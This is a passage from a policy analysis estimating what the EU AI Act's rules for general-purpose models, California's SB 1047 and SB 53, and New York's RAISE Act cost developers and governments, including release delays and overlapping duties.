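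The estimate also includes the cost of rules that never became law. It is based on Article 28b, the European Parliament's version from June 2023, because that was the strictest text under consideration. Article 28b would have required a quality management system and registration in an EU database, which neither Article 53 nor Article 55 requires. Leaving out the quality management system would cut the 10^25 FLOP estimate by a third, to about €650,000. But developers probably still bear most of that cost, because the Code's framework and its rules on who in the company is responsible for risk serve a similar purpose.

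The Future Society called its figure an "upper bound" on how onerous the rules could be, but the Code has since gone further than the estimate in several places. The estimate excludes the computing power used in tests and the cost of protecting the weights, reporting incidents and monitoring a model after release. It covers some legal work, since three of the five people on the team are operations and legal officers, but not outside lawyers or a dispute with the AI Office.

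The team looks too small for the Code. Two researchers working for four months can spend two person-months on each of the four risks that every developer has to assess. The estimate pays for even less outside evaluation, an average of 15 days of expert work per model at 10^25 FLOP. If three evaluators (a number assumed for illustration) each spent the Code's 20 days on each of the four risks, they would work 240 days in total and charge $720,000 at the same daily rate, nearly five times the estimate for the whole item. That is $180,000 per risk, close to the rough cost of one government test implied by IFP's budget.

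The Future Society used the estimate to argue for stricter binding requirements on models above 10^24 FLOP, which it recommended "with great confidence that this would not hinder innovation". But it made several choices that raised the estimate. It used San Francisco salaries, which it thought were two to three times European ones, and assumed that nine in ten models at 10^26 FLOP would fail their first outside evaluation. It called the results back-of-the-envelope calculations and acknowledged that it had little data. The main problem with the estimate seems to be that nobody in 2023 knew what the rules would contain.

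### How far an early estimate can miss

The EU has underestimated compliance costs for a small group of technology companies before. The Commission's impact assessment for the Digital Markets Act forecast total costs of about €10 million a year, or less than €2 million per company. *The Digital Markets Act as an EU Digital Tax* (Barczentewicz, 2025) compares that forecast with what the companies reported at workshops after the law took effect. Amazon put its costs "multiple orders of magnitude" above the forecast. Meta reported that compliance had taken more than 11,000 employees and close to 600,000 engineering hours, and Google reported that about 3,000 people had worked full-time for two years on a single article of the law.

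Meta's hours average 55 for each of the 11,000 employees and total about 330 years of full-time work. At the average salary in The Future Society's team, about €290,000, that work would cost roughly €97 million, or €48 million a year over two years, about 25 times the official forecast per company. Google's 3,000 people would cost about €870 million a year, more than 400 times the forecast.

The companies had an interest in making the Digital Markets Act look expensive, and nobody outside them has checked the numbers. Barczentewicz is a critic of the law and describes it as a tax on American companies. The law also forces companies to redesign products and share data with competitors, while the AI Act's GPAI rules mainly require them to test, document and secure their models, so an error on the same scale is less likely for the AI Act. Still, even a tenth of Meta's apparent overrun would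 more than double The Future Society's estimate.

### The estimate with a larger team and current training costs

The largest model in The Future Society's estimates, at 10^26 FLOP, is the best starting point for recalculating the cost, because the biggest developers have passed that level. Its compliance cost is €1.41 million, or about $1.7 million at the recent exchange rate. The table below multiplies that cost by ten and by fifty, as if the internal team grew from five people to 50 or 250 and every other cost grew in proportion.

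Training costs are less certain, since developers rarely publish them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives Epoch AI's estimate of $41 million for GPT-4's training run, and quotes a prediction that frontier models would cost around $1 billion to train in 2024 and around $10 billion in the next generation. The table uses the two predicted costs. It also includes Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million to rent the chips for a 10^26 FLOP run, as an example of a cheaper model that still falls under the strictest rules.

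| Internal team | Compliance cost per model | Share of a $70M run | Share of a $1B run | Share of a $10B run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | $1.7M | 2.4% | 0.17% | 0.02% |
| 50 people | $17M | 24% | 1.7% | 0.17% |
| 250 people | $83M | 119% | 8.3% | 0.8% |

The table, which is an illustration rather than a forecast, shows that a leading developer could afford a team fifty times larger than The Future Society assumed. Even the most expensive case comes to less than 1% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026.

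For a company that trains a model of the same size cheaply, the largest team, of 250 people, would cost more than the training run, but such a company probably wouldn't need that many. It can skip some of the testing, including the outside evaluation, if its model is no more capable than another company's model that has already gone through the full process. To do so, the Code requires it to have "sufficient visibility" into the other model's design, abilities and safeguards. A company can easily meet that condition for its own earlier models or for an open-weight model, but hardly ever for a competitor's closed one.

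The table shows costs per model, and a developer may release several models in a year. A permanent team of 250 people, at The Future Society's salary figures, would cost about $86 million a year however many models it tested. The team would need about 5.3 months for each model of this size, so it could test two a year, one after the other. The cost of complying with the law would be less than $86 million, since some of those people would have worked on safety anyway.

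### Estimates for high-risk systems

The best-known estimates of the AI Act's cost do not cover its rules for companies that make general-purpose models. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how companies might get around the Act, gives estimates of up to €400,000 to bring some "AI systems and models" into compliance, and of up to 17% on top of development costs. Such figures go back to work around the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, including a supporting study by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, which examined the rules for high-risk systems such as software for hiring. That work left out general-purpose models because the Commission's 2021 proposal contained no duties for the companies that make them.

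Thousands of companies, many of them small, make high-risk systems. An estimate of 17% of project cost may make sense for a project of a few million euros, but for a $1 billion training run it would come to $170 million, about 360 times the €400,000 maximum for one system. The percentage doesn't apply to a run that large because the duties don't grow in proportion to the training budget.

The rules for high-risk systems may cost more than the 2021 work suggested. Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated in 2024 that a company would spend about $600,000 to make one high-risk system comply and another $100,000 a year after that, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

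The Future Society took its €360,000 for documentation and quality management from the 2021 impact assessment's figures for a high-risk system, which were up to €30,000 for documentation and about €330,000 for quality management. It reasoned that a general-purpose model is more complicated but Article 28b was less strict, so the two differences would roughly cancel out. More than a third of its estimate at 10^25 FLOP therefore depends on this guess.

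### Figures from 2025 and 2026

Neither the Commission nor any developer appears to have published an estimate of what the GPAI rules cost a company since they began to apply in August 2025. The Code contains no figure either. Samwald and colleagues said only that assessing systemic risk merits "significant investment of time and resources".

The closest thing to a figure comes from *Spotlight November 2025* (2025) by the International Center for Law & Economics, an American research organisation critical of EU digital regulation. In comments to the US trade representative, it put the direct compliance costs of several EU laws, including the AI Act, at more than $100 million a year for major American technology companies. At The Future Society's salaries, $100 million would pay for about 290 full-time staff, which is not absurd for a company the size of Google.

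But the figure is hard to use. It is unclear whether each company pays $100 million or all of them together, and the figure covers costs that a law "imposes or is likely to impose". ICLE gave the same minimum for the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act and the EU's data protection law, although the three laws place very different requirements on companies. Its figure for the AI Act would also include the postponed rules for high-risk systems.

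Another industry estimate leaves the AI Act out of its published breakdown. *New Study Finds EU Digital Regulations Cost U.S. Companies* (2025), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, puts American companies' direct cost of complying with EU digital rules at $2.2 billion a year. The Digital Markets Act accounts for about $1 billion and the Digital Services Act for $750 million, which leaves about $450 million for every other rule in the study. Direct compliance is about 2% of the headline figure of up to $97.6 billion a year, which consists almost entirely of potential fines and lost revenue.

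Without cost data, the AI Office can't easily tell which duties cost a lot and achieve little. It would need figures from the companies, which have a reason to exaggerate. It could ask signatories to record staff hours for each part of the Code, which would at least make the figures comparable.

### Industry's objections and the replies

Business groups objected to the Code while it was still a draft. In December 2024, Heiber and Torres (2024), of the US Chamber of Commerce, wrote that it went beyond the Act and created "unnecessary compliance hurdles". They also thought it would burden American companies disproportionately and put their security and intellectual property at risk. The strictest rules do fall mostly on American companies, but any rule for the most capable models would, since more than half of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list are American.

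Some large providers said they wouldn't sign an earlier draft of the code of practice, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft all signed the final version, but they may still find it expensive and have signed because the alternatives cost more. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* noted that the Commission promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden" compared with companies that prove compliance in other ways.

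Companies had a stronger legal argument against compulsory outside testing. Article 55 requires a developer to evaluate its model but not to hire anyone else to do so, and some in the industry wanted outside tests to remain voluntary. The drafters kept the requirement but allowed the two exceptions. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil-society groups, defended the requirement in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, arguing that independent assessment brings in wider expertise and builds trust that the results are objective. ALLAI also welcomed the requirement but thought loopholes remained.

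The drafters were right to keep outside testing. Without it, the small AI Safety unit would have to hire many more engineers or trust the companies' own results. A $720,000 outside evaluation shifts the expense to the developer, which can pay for it more easily than the AI Office can recruit engineers.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* answers the charge of excessive burden by arguing that few companies bear it and that most developers can build on existing models without excessive regulation. This argument doesn't address what each covered firm pays.

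ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, criticised the Commission's economic assessments of its digital laws, including the AI Act, for counting only direct compliance and administrative costs. It accepted that the laws had benefits, but expected the main costs to come from changes in how companies invest and what they sell. The Future Society's estimate also leaves out indirect costs.

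Until there are formal standards for evaluating models, developers also have to pay experts to design much of each test, as well as to run it. Frontier labs have asked for clearer guidance on how to comply, according to Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, but evaluation methods are advancing faster than the standards that would let a company reuse its results in other countries. The Future Society based its low price for an outside evaluation on the assumption that such tests would become routine, like safety inspections of medical devices. Researchers at RAND have proposed an EU task force to write standards for evaluating GPAI models.

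## Cost estimates for California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed

California's legislature tried to regulate frontier developers before the EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect. It passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The dispute over the bill produced the best-known American claims about what such regulation would cost. A much less demanding bill by Wiener, SB 53, became law in September 2025.

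### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 would have covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 FLOP and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. At the rental price Heim and Koessler used in 2024, 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million, so a developer would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to reach the dollar threshold. If chip prices have followed their trend, $100 million now buys about twice as much computing. A state agency could have changed the FLOP threshold from 2027 but not the dollar threshold, so the bill would have kept covering only the biggest spenders. A company that spent more than $10 million adapting someone else's covered model could also have counted as a developer.

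Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer would have had to protect a model against theft, including by well-funded hacking groups, before training began. By then, it would also have needed the ability to shut down the training run and every copy of the model it controlled, and a written safety and security protocol. The protocol would have explained how the developer would test the model, what would make it order a shutdown, and which senior staff were responsible. The developer would have published a redacted copy and shown the attorney general the full one on request.

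Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as a chemical weapon that killed large numbers of people or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. It would have had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and it could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. After release, it would have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, have a senior executive sign a yearly statement of compliance, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

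Some of the cost would have fallen on companies that train no models. Cloud providers would have had to check the identity of any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, keep the records for seven years, and be able to cut off the customer's access.

SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue a developer for up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. If the compute cost $1 billion, the maximum fines would have been $100 million and then $300 million. The fines would have applied only if the violation caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. Companies can already be sued for negligence, so the bill would mainly have added the fines, a state official with clear authority to sue, and a published protocol that a court could judge the company against.

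### How the planned regulator shrank

*SB 1047* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill's March 2024 version, describes a new Frontier Model Division inside the state's technology department. Its staff would have reviewed developers' yearly certifications, written safety standards, accredited outside auditors, published anonymised incident reports and advised the attorney general on violations.

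By June, legislators planned to move the Division to the Government Operations Agency, put it under a five-member board, and have it charge developers fees to cover its costs. The analysis of that version, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), includes no estimate of those costs. The closest comparison is the California commission proposed in 2026. It had stronger powers, and the state's analysts expected it to cost tens of millions of dollars a year.

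In August the legislature removed the Division. It left a nine-member board, which would have approved changes to the thresholds, and told the agency to write rules for auditors.

This made the bill cheaper for the state but not necessarily for developers. The June version required audits from 2028, and the final version moved that date up to 2026. Private auditors paid by the developers would have done much of the checking that the Division was meant to organise, and the state would have had few technical staff of its own to notice a weak audit. The FAA had the same problem with Boeing, even though it had far more engineers.

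### What opponents and supporters said SB 1047 would cost

The most quoted estimate came from *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills*, published in August 2024 by the consultancy Encina Advisors. It predicted that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries would close or leave the state. Encina did not name a client. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed SB 1047, hosts the study on its website and publicised it nine days later in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024).

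Encina collected published statistics on the size of California's AI industry and argued that uncertainty about liability would drive firms away. It did not survey companies or model their decisions. It acknowledged that the potential loss was hard to quantify, and it did not estimate how many firms or jobs California would lose, when it would lose them, or what compliance would cost each company.

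The statistics measure what California has, which is an upper limit on what it could lose. The largest relevant figure is $1.86 billion a year in state income tax, paid by 111,259 workers in the industry category that includes OpenAI and Anthropic. That category covers research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences, so it includes many people whose work is unrelated to AI. If a tenth of the category's workers left, the state would lose about $186 million a year, but Encina gave no reason to expect a tenth, or any other share, to leave.

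The study also contains errors. Encina called a rise in capital gains tax from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion a 32% increase, when it is 132%. It also reported that the San Francisco Bay Area had 59% of American AI job postings and that all of California had 15.31%. Those figures come from different data companies and cannot both be right.

Encina argued that the bill would affect start-ups, relying on questions from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz about whether researchers' salaries and data would count towards the $100 million threshold. The June text had already settled this by counting only computing, at cloud prices. Encina also warned that cheaper computing would bring start-ups under the bill, but the threshold prevented that unless a start-up spent $100 million on training.

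The better argument against SB 1047 was about larger companies. Researchers had shown that carefully chosen prompts could get past the safeguards of every leading chatbot they tried, so a developer might not be able to state honestly that its model posed no unreasonable risk. Legislators partly addressed this in the August amendments by replacing a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care, which a company can meet even if its safeguards sometimes fail.

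The developers warned about the bill but, like Encina, gave no figures. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI wanted Congress, not California, to regulate AI and suggested that companies would leave the state to avoid the bill. Anthropic argued that an earlier version would create complex legal obligations, because the attorney general could sue for negligence before any disaster had happened. The August amendments removed most fines that could apply before a disaster.

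Supporters didn't produce a cost estimate either. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the requirements "not onerous" because they applied only to very expensive models and matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi reviewed the bill clause by clause and identified the yearly audit as the first duty that might add real costs. He presumed that anyone spending $100 million on a model could easily afford the audit, but added that this was not his area of expertise.

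He was probably right about affordability. On the assumptions used earlier, the outside evaluation that the EU's Code of Practice calls for might cost $720,000 per model. An audit at that price would cost 0.7% as much as the smallest training run that SB 1047 covered. The shutdown and security duties are harder to price because nobody outside the companies knows how much of that work they had already done.

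Explaining his veto in a passage quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), Newsom objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks, and did not account for whether a system was deployed somewhere risky. Cost was not the main reason he gave. He was objecting to the bill's focus on a few very large models, which was supposed to keep its costs low.

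### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, who recommended in June 2025 that the state start by requiring developers to disclose how they manage risk. Wiener based SB 53 on their report. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) sets out the main duties in the final bill, which took effect in January 2026.

| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as enacted |
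|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million of computing | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Written before training, with detailed required contents | Published framework; the developer chooses its own standards |
| Ability to shut down a model | Required | Dropped |
| Release of a new model | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk remains | Allowed, with a published report |
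| Outside audit | Every year | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Checks by cloud companies | Required | Dropped |

SB 53 kept the duties that mostly involve writing and dropped nearly all the ones that involve engineering or paying outsiders. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. They must give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and they can't punish employees who go to the authorities.

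Legislators lightened the bill again shortly before the final vote. *SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature's analysis for that vote, lists the changes of 5 September. Legislators removed the independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also replaced a duty to publish assessments of internal models with the confidential summaries.

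Anthropic supported the bill and wrote that it would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other frontier companies already followed. If so, the compliance cost is close to zero. But Anthropic also warned that without the law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety programmes. If that warning was right, the law's cost is the money companies would otherwise have saved by cutting back.

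The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. They thought the quarterly summaries were unnecessary and a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and they wanted companies to have 60 days to correct mistakes. They also objected that the revenue threshold left out small companies with powerful models, such as China's DeepSeek. Removing the threshold would have made the law more expensive to run, because the state would have had to oversee more firms.

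### What California budgeted

California's legislative analysts estimated what SB 53 would cost the state but not what it would cost developers. In August 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations reported that the state Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, expected to need eight staff and $2 million a year. The department could implement the law only with extra money. A separate $2.5 million would pay for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers that is unrelated to overseeing developers.

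The September amendments moved incident reports from the Department of Justice to the Office of Emergency Services. The analysts then thought the emergency office might need low millions of dollars each year and that the Justice Department's costs might start in the low hundreds of thousands.

The governor's budget proposal for the year from July 2026 requested two posts and $618,000 a year for the Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The Justice Department still requested eight posts, at $2.2 million in the first year and $2.1 million a year after that, although it was no longer responsible for handling incident reports. The California Assembly's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* approved both requests unchanged.

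The total is ten posts and $2.8 million a year. If the law covers about ten large developers, the state spends about $280,000 on each, a tenth of what the European Commission spends on each company under the Digital Services Act. The cost is low because California's officials collect documents and can go to court, but don't test models or approve releases.

In the same budget agenda, the Justice Department asked for three posts and $1.1 million to pursue illegal online gambling, and expected to handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years. At that rate, eight posts could handle three to five cases at once if the staff did nothing else. Cases about frontier models would probably need more expert witnesses, and the developers could afford better lawyers than most gambling sites can.

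### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The amended law drops the original bill's ban on risky releases and limits fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, who must publish a safety framework. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, a stricter deadline than California's.

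New York also kept a dedicated office to oversee developers, which California gave up. The office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and normally recovers its costs from the companies it regulates, so developers may have to pay for it. Developers have no duties under the law until it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### The first year of SB 53

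The first visible cost of SB 53 was for writing another document. In December 2025 Anthropic published a framework specifically for the law, although it already had a public policy on managing the risks of its models. A company with an existing policy can reuse most of the material, but its lawyers have to check every sentence because SB 53 lets the attorney general fine a large developer for breaking its own framework.

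In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework called for. OpenAI denied breaking the law. An accusation like this creates some legal work and embarrassment for a company but carries no penalty by itself, because only the attorney general can seek the law's fines. It also gives developers a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is cheaper to comply with than a precise one and SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the safeguards.

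The state probably had little capacity to investigate in the first half of the year. The law took effect in January, but the governor requested the new posts for the budget year that began in July, and the Justice Department had warned that it couldn't do the work without new money.

Much of what developers send the state is confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much work the law creates. If ten companies each file a summary every three months, the two new staff at the Office of Emergency Services would have 40 summaries to read each year, as well as incident reports. From 1 January 2027, the office must also produce a yearly report with anonymised information about the incidents it has reviewed.

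### Did developers leave California?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies most affected by SB 53, still have their headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area. OpenAI had warned in 2024 that other companies would leave California. In October 2025, a month after Newsom signed the law, the state's attorney general announced that OpenAI had promised to stay as part of the agreement that allowed it to restructure.

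This doesn't disprove Encina's prediction, which was about SB 1047. Encina expected companies to leave because of uncertain liability, and SB 53 neither bans risky releases nor links fines to the cost of training. Headquarters location is also a crude measure, since a company can keep its head office in San Francisco while hiring new researchers elsewhere.

SB 1047 seems unlikely to have driven many companies out of California. According to Fortune, Wiener called the threat to leave a "tired argument" because the bill would have applied to any company offering its services to Californians, wherever it was based. A developer could have avoided the bill only by giving up its customers in the most populous American state.

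Encina's figures also show how much a company would lose by leaving California. Bay Area start-ups received $27.4 billion of AI investment in 2023, more than half the world total. Encina thought other states had enough AI companies and workers to attract firms from California, and in its data on job postings, Texas ranked second and New York third. New York has since passed a law much like SB 53, so a developer could no longer avoid regulation by moving there.

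### How many hours does compliance take?

If neither side priced the duties, one could try to count the hours of work they require. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) compares official estimates for three sets of rules with answers from AI chatbots. Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours their company would need to comply.

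Two of the three were California privacy rules, which apply to ordinary businesses that handle personal data. One requires a company to assess the risks of using that data, and the other covers automated decisions about matters such as loans and jobs. The third was a Biden administration proposal to make developers of advanced models and owners of large computing clusters report to the Bureau of Industry and Security every quarter.

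| Hours per company in the first year | Official estimate | Claude and Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy risk assessment | 120 | 400–580 | 90–250 |
| Automated decisions | 240–360 | 450–730 | 80–300 |
| Federal reporting by AI developers | 333 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) | 280 |

Rinehart concluded that officials were probably underestimating the burden, while accepting that the chatbots' answers were not definitive. The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. The chatbots had no access to any company's time records, so they could only produce plausible numbers from the rules and what they had read about compliance. They disagreed with each other as much as with the officials. For the federal rule, Claude's estimate was four times ChatGPT's, and ChatGPT's was lower than the government's. Newer models reason much better, but they still couldn't know how long the work takes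 at a company that has never published its hours.

The official figures are also uncertain. Economists working for California estimated 120 hours per business after talking to people in the industry. They valued each hour at $56.40, the simple average of the wages of a clerk, a compliance officer and a lawyer, for a total of $6,768. At the $148 an hour that Rinehart found for cybersecurity consultants, the same 120 hours cost $17,760. Using that rate with the chatbots' highest estimate, 580 hours, raises the cost to about $86,000, nearly 13 times the official figure.

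Rinehart got the federal figure of 333 hours per company by dividing the Bureau's estimate of 5,000 hours a year in total by 15, the top of its range of "between zero and 15 companies". With five companies, it would be 1,000 hours each, close to Claude's estimate. Three business groups told the Bureau that 5,000 hours was far too low, and Peko Wan, the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, thought the rule could cost each company $570,000 to $815,500 a year. By comparison, 333 hours would cost about $33,500 at the $100.61 an hour that California's economists allowed for a lawyer.

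Government estimates of paperwork can be too low or too high. Rinehart cited a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. The review found one estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

But such an error matters much less when a rule covers few companies. California's risk assessments could apply to as many as 52,326 businesses, so each extra hour per business could add that many hours to the total. If the federal rule covered 15 companies and Claude was right, the government would have underestimated the total by about 12,000 hours, or a year's work for six people.

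### Why the estimates cannot be added up

These figures measure different things under different rules, so adding them together would not give a single cost for regulating frontier developers in America.

| Figure | Who produced it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| "Substantial portions" of an industry | Encina Advisors | Firms predicted to close or leave under SB 1047, with no amount |
| $1.86 billion a year | Encina Advisors | Income tax that a broad research industry already pays |
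| $2.8 million a year | Governor's proposal, reported by the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee | State staff and other costs for SB 53 |
| $2.5 million in total | State agency, reported by the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations | Planning a public computing cluster |
| 333 hours a year | Rinehart, from the federal estimate | One company's reporting under a proposed federal rule |
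| $570,000 to $815,500 a year | Peko Wan, quoted by Rinehart | One company's cost under the same federal rule |

Relocation also differs from the other costs because it is mostly a transfer for the country as a whole. If a developer moved from San Francisco to Austin, California would lose the income tax its staff pay, but most of the jobs and research would still exist. When a company pays a lawyer to write a report, or the state pays an official to read it, the country loses the other work those people would have done.

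It would make sense to add the state's staff costs to the companies' reporting costs if somebody measured both for the same law. As a rough guide, if SB 53 covered 15 companies and cost each of them $815,500 a year, the top of Wan's range, they would spend about $12.2 million in total. The state's $2.8 million would bring that to about $15 million.

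## Delay, overlapping laws and the burden on smaller developers

The cost estimates for Europe and the American states mostly cover staff and paperwork. They leave out the sales a company loses when a rule delays a product, and they don't show how much work a company repeats for different governments or how much heavier the same bill is for a small company.

### What a late release costs

A rough value for a delay is:

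cost of delay = annual revenue × share from the new model × weeks lost ÷ 52

Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year, a new model would bring in 20% of that, and a rule delays the release by eight weeks (all invented figures). The lost sales are $10 billion × 0.2 × 8 ÷ 52, or about $308 million. A permanent safety team of 250 people would cost about $86 million a year at The Future Society's salaries, so the delay costs about as much as employing the team for three and a half years.

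| Delay | Late everywhere | Late only in the EU, with 20% of sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $38M | $8M |
| 4 weeks | $154M | $31M |
| 8 weeks | $308M | $62M |
| 26 weeks | $1,000M | $200M |

The formula probably overstates the developer's loss. It counts revenue rather than profit, and a company that isn't yet running a model for customers saves the computing costs. Some customers keep paying for the old model while they wait, and others go to a rival, whose gain offsets part of the loss for the economy as a whole. But the formula leaves out what customers lose, and they often get more out of a model than they pay for it.

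The cost of a rule should include only the delay that the rule adds. The EU's Code of Practice calls for at least 20 working days of testing for most risks. A developer may lose no time if it tests while finishing the product. If it starts testing only when the product is otherwise ready, it loses four weeks, worth $154 million in the example, which is more than 200 times the $720,000 that an outside evaluation might cost.

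Some delays are also worthwhile. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to vetted organisations because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points out that no authority could have compelled that decision. The lost sales were therefore not a cost of regulation. If a law had required the same restraint, they would have been the cost of avoiding harm.

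### AI products that reached Europe late

The best count of late releases is GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of these 68 cases to regulation. Another nine had other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

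GovAI relied on public sources, including the companies' own explanations, and a company has an incentive to blame a regulator for a product that wasn't ready. The count also gives a minor model the same weight as a flagship. Europeans waited for the most capable model of the day only once, when the Claude 3 Opus web app arrived in the EU 71 days late. Software developers there could use the model through its programming interface from the start.

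The main obstacle was data protection law, particularly the rules on training models with personal data, which affected images, audio and live video more than text. Meta had the worst record, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU. In 2024 it withheld versions of its Llama model that handle images as well as text. Meta gives these models away under an open licence, so European companies that wanted to build on them lost out too. According to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*, Meta still planned to release them in the UK, which has nearly the same privacy law. GovAI attributed this kind of difference to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and its slowness to explain how the law applies to language models. If that is right, clearer guidance would remove some of the delay without weakening privacy.

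Competition law has delayed Apple's AI products in Europe. Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones in April 2025, about five months after its American launch. In June 2026 Apple announced that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that autumn's software. The company blamed the Digital Markets Act, saying the law would force it to give any rival assistant direct access to users' private data and control over other apps. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) describes the company's alternative, an intermediary program for rival assistants that it would introduce over 18 months.

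The Commission refused. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that nothing in the law prohibited Apple from launching the product and that Apple had only asked for an 18-month exemption, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). In October, Aymeric's *Siri AI* (2026) reported that Bloomberg thought Apple had hoped frustrated customers would turn against the regulator, and that Bloomberg expected no change before 2027. Siri AI runs on Macs sold in the EU, so the dispute is about access to the phone, not rules on AI models.

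There is much less evidence that the AI Act has caused delays. When OpenAI delayed a new ChatGPT feature in the EU in 2024, reports linked the delay to the Act's ban on systems that infer people's emotions. Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, noted that the ban covers only workplaces and education, and OpenAI released the feature across the EU that October. GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any model. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study period, and the Commission could not enforce them until after that period ended.

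Delays had also become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies didn't delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or the UK. But on 12 June the US government barred people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and its sister model Fable, and Anthropic withdrew both. GovAI thought that American national-security policy might now limit Europe's access to frontier AI more than European regulation does.

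Studies of releases can't count products that were never built. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites a working paper which found that the EU's data protection law drove about a third of the apps out of Google's Play Store and cut the value users got from the app market by about a third. Most app makers are small, though, and a frontier developer has far more to lose by leaving a market of 27 countries.

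### Several laws, similar duties

A developer that sells in Europe, California and New York answers to the EU's AI Office, California's Office of Emergency Services and an office within New York's Department of Financial Services. How much work it repeats depends on how similar their rules are.

CSIS compared nine sets of rules and commitments up to June 2026: the safety chapter of the EU's Code, the voluntary commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, a proposal by Anthropic, and six American state bills, including SB 1047 and SB 53. Four duties recurred. A developer has to write a safety framework, publish it (often with parts blacked out), assess each model for dangerous abilities, and reduce the risks it finds.

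One document can therefore meet many of the requirements of several governments. A framework written for the EU covers nearly everything the states ask for, because the Code includes more risks than any state law. But reusing it in California adds legal risk, because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, including any extra commitments made for the EU. This gives lawyers a reason to write a separate, shorter document for each government.

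The laws agree less on the details.

| | EU Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Harm in the central definition | Includes a single death, a serious security breach or a violation of rights | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Same as California | Same as California |
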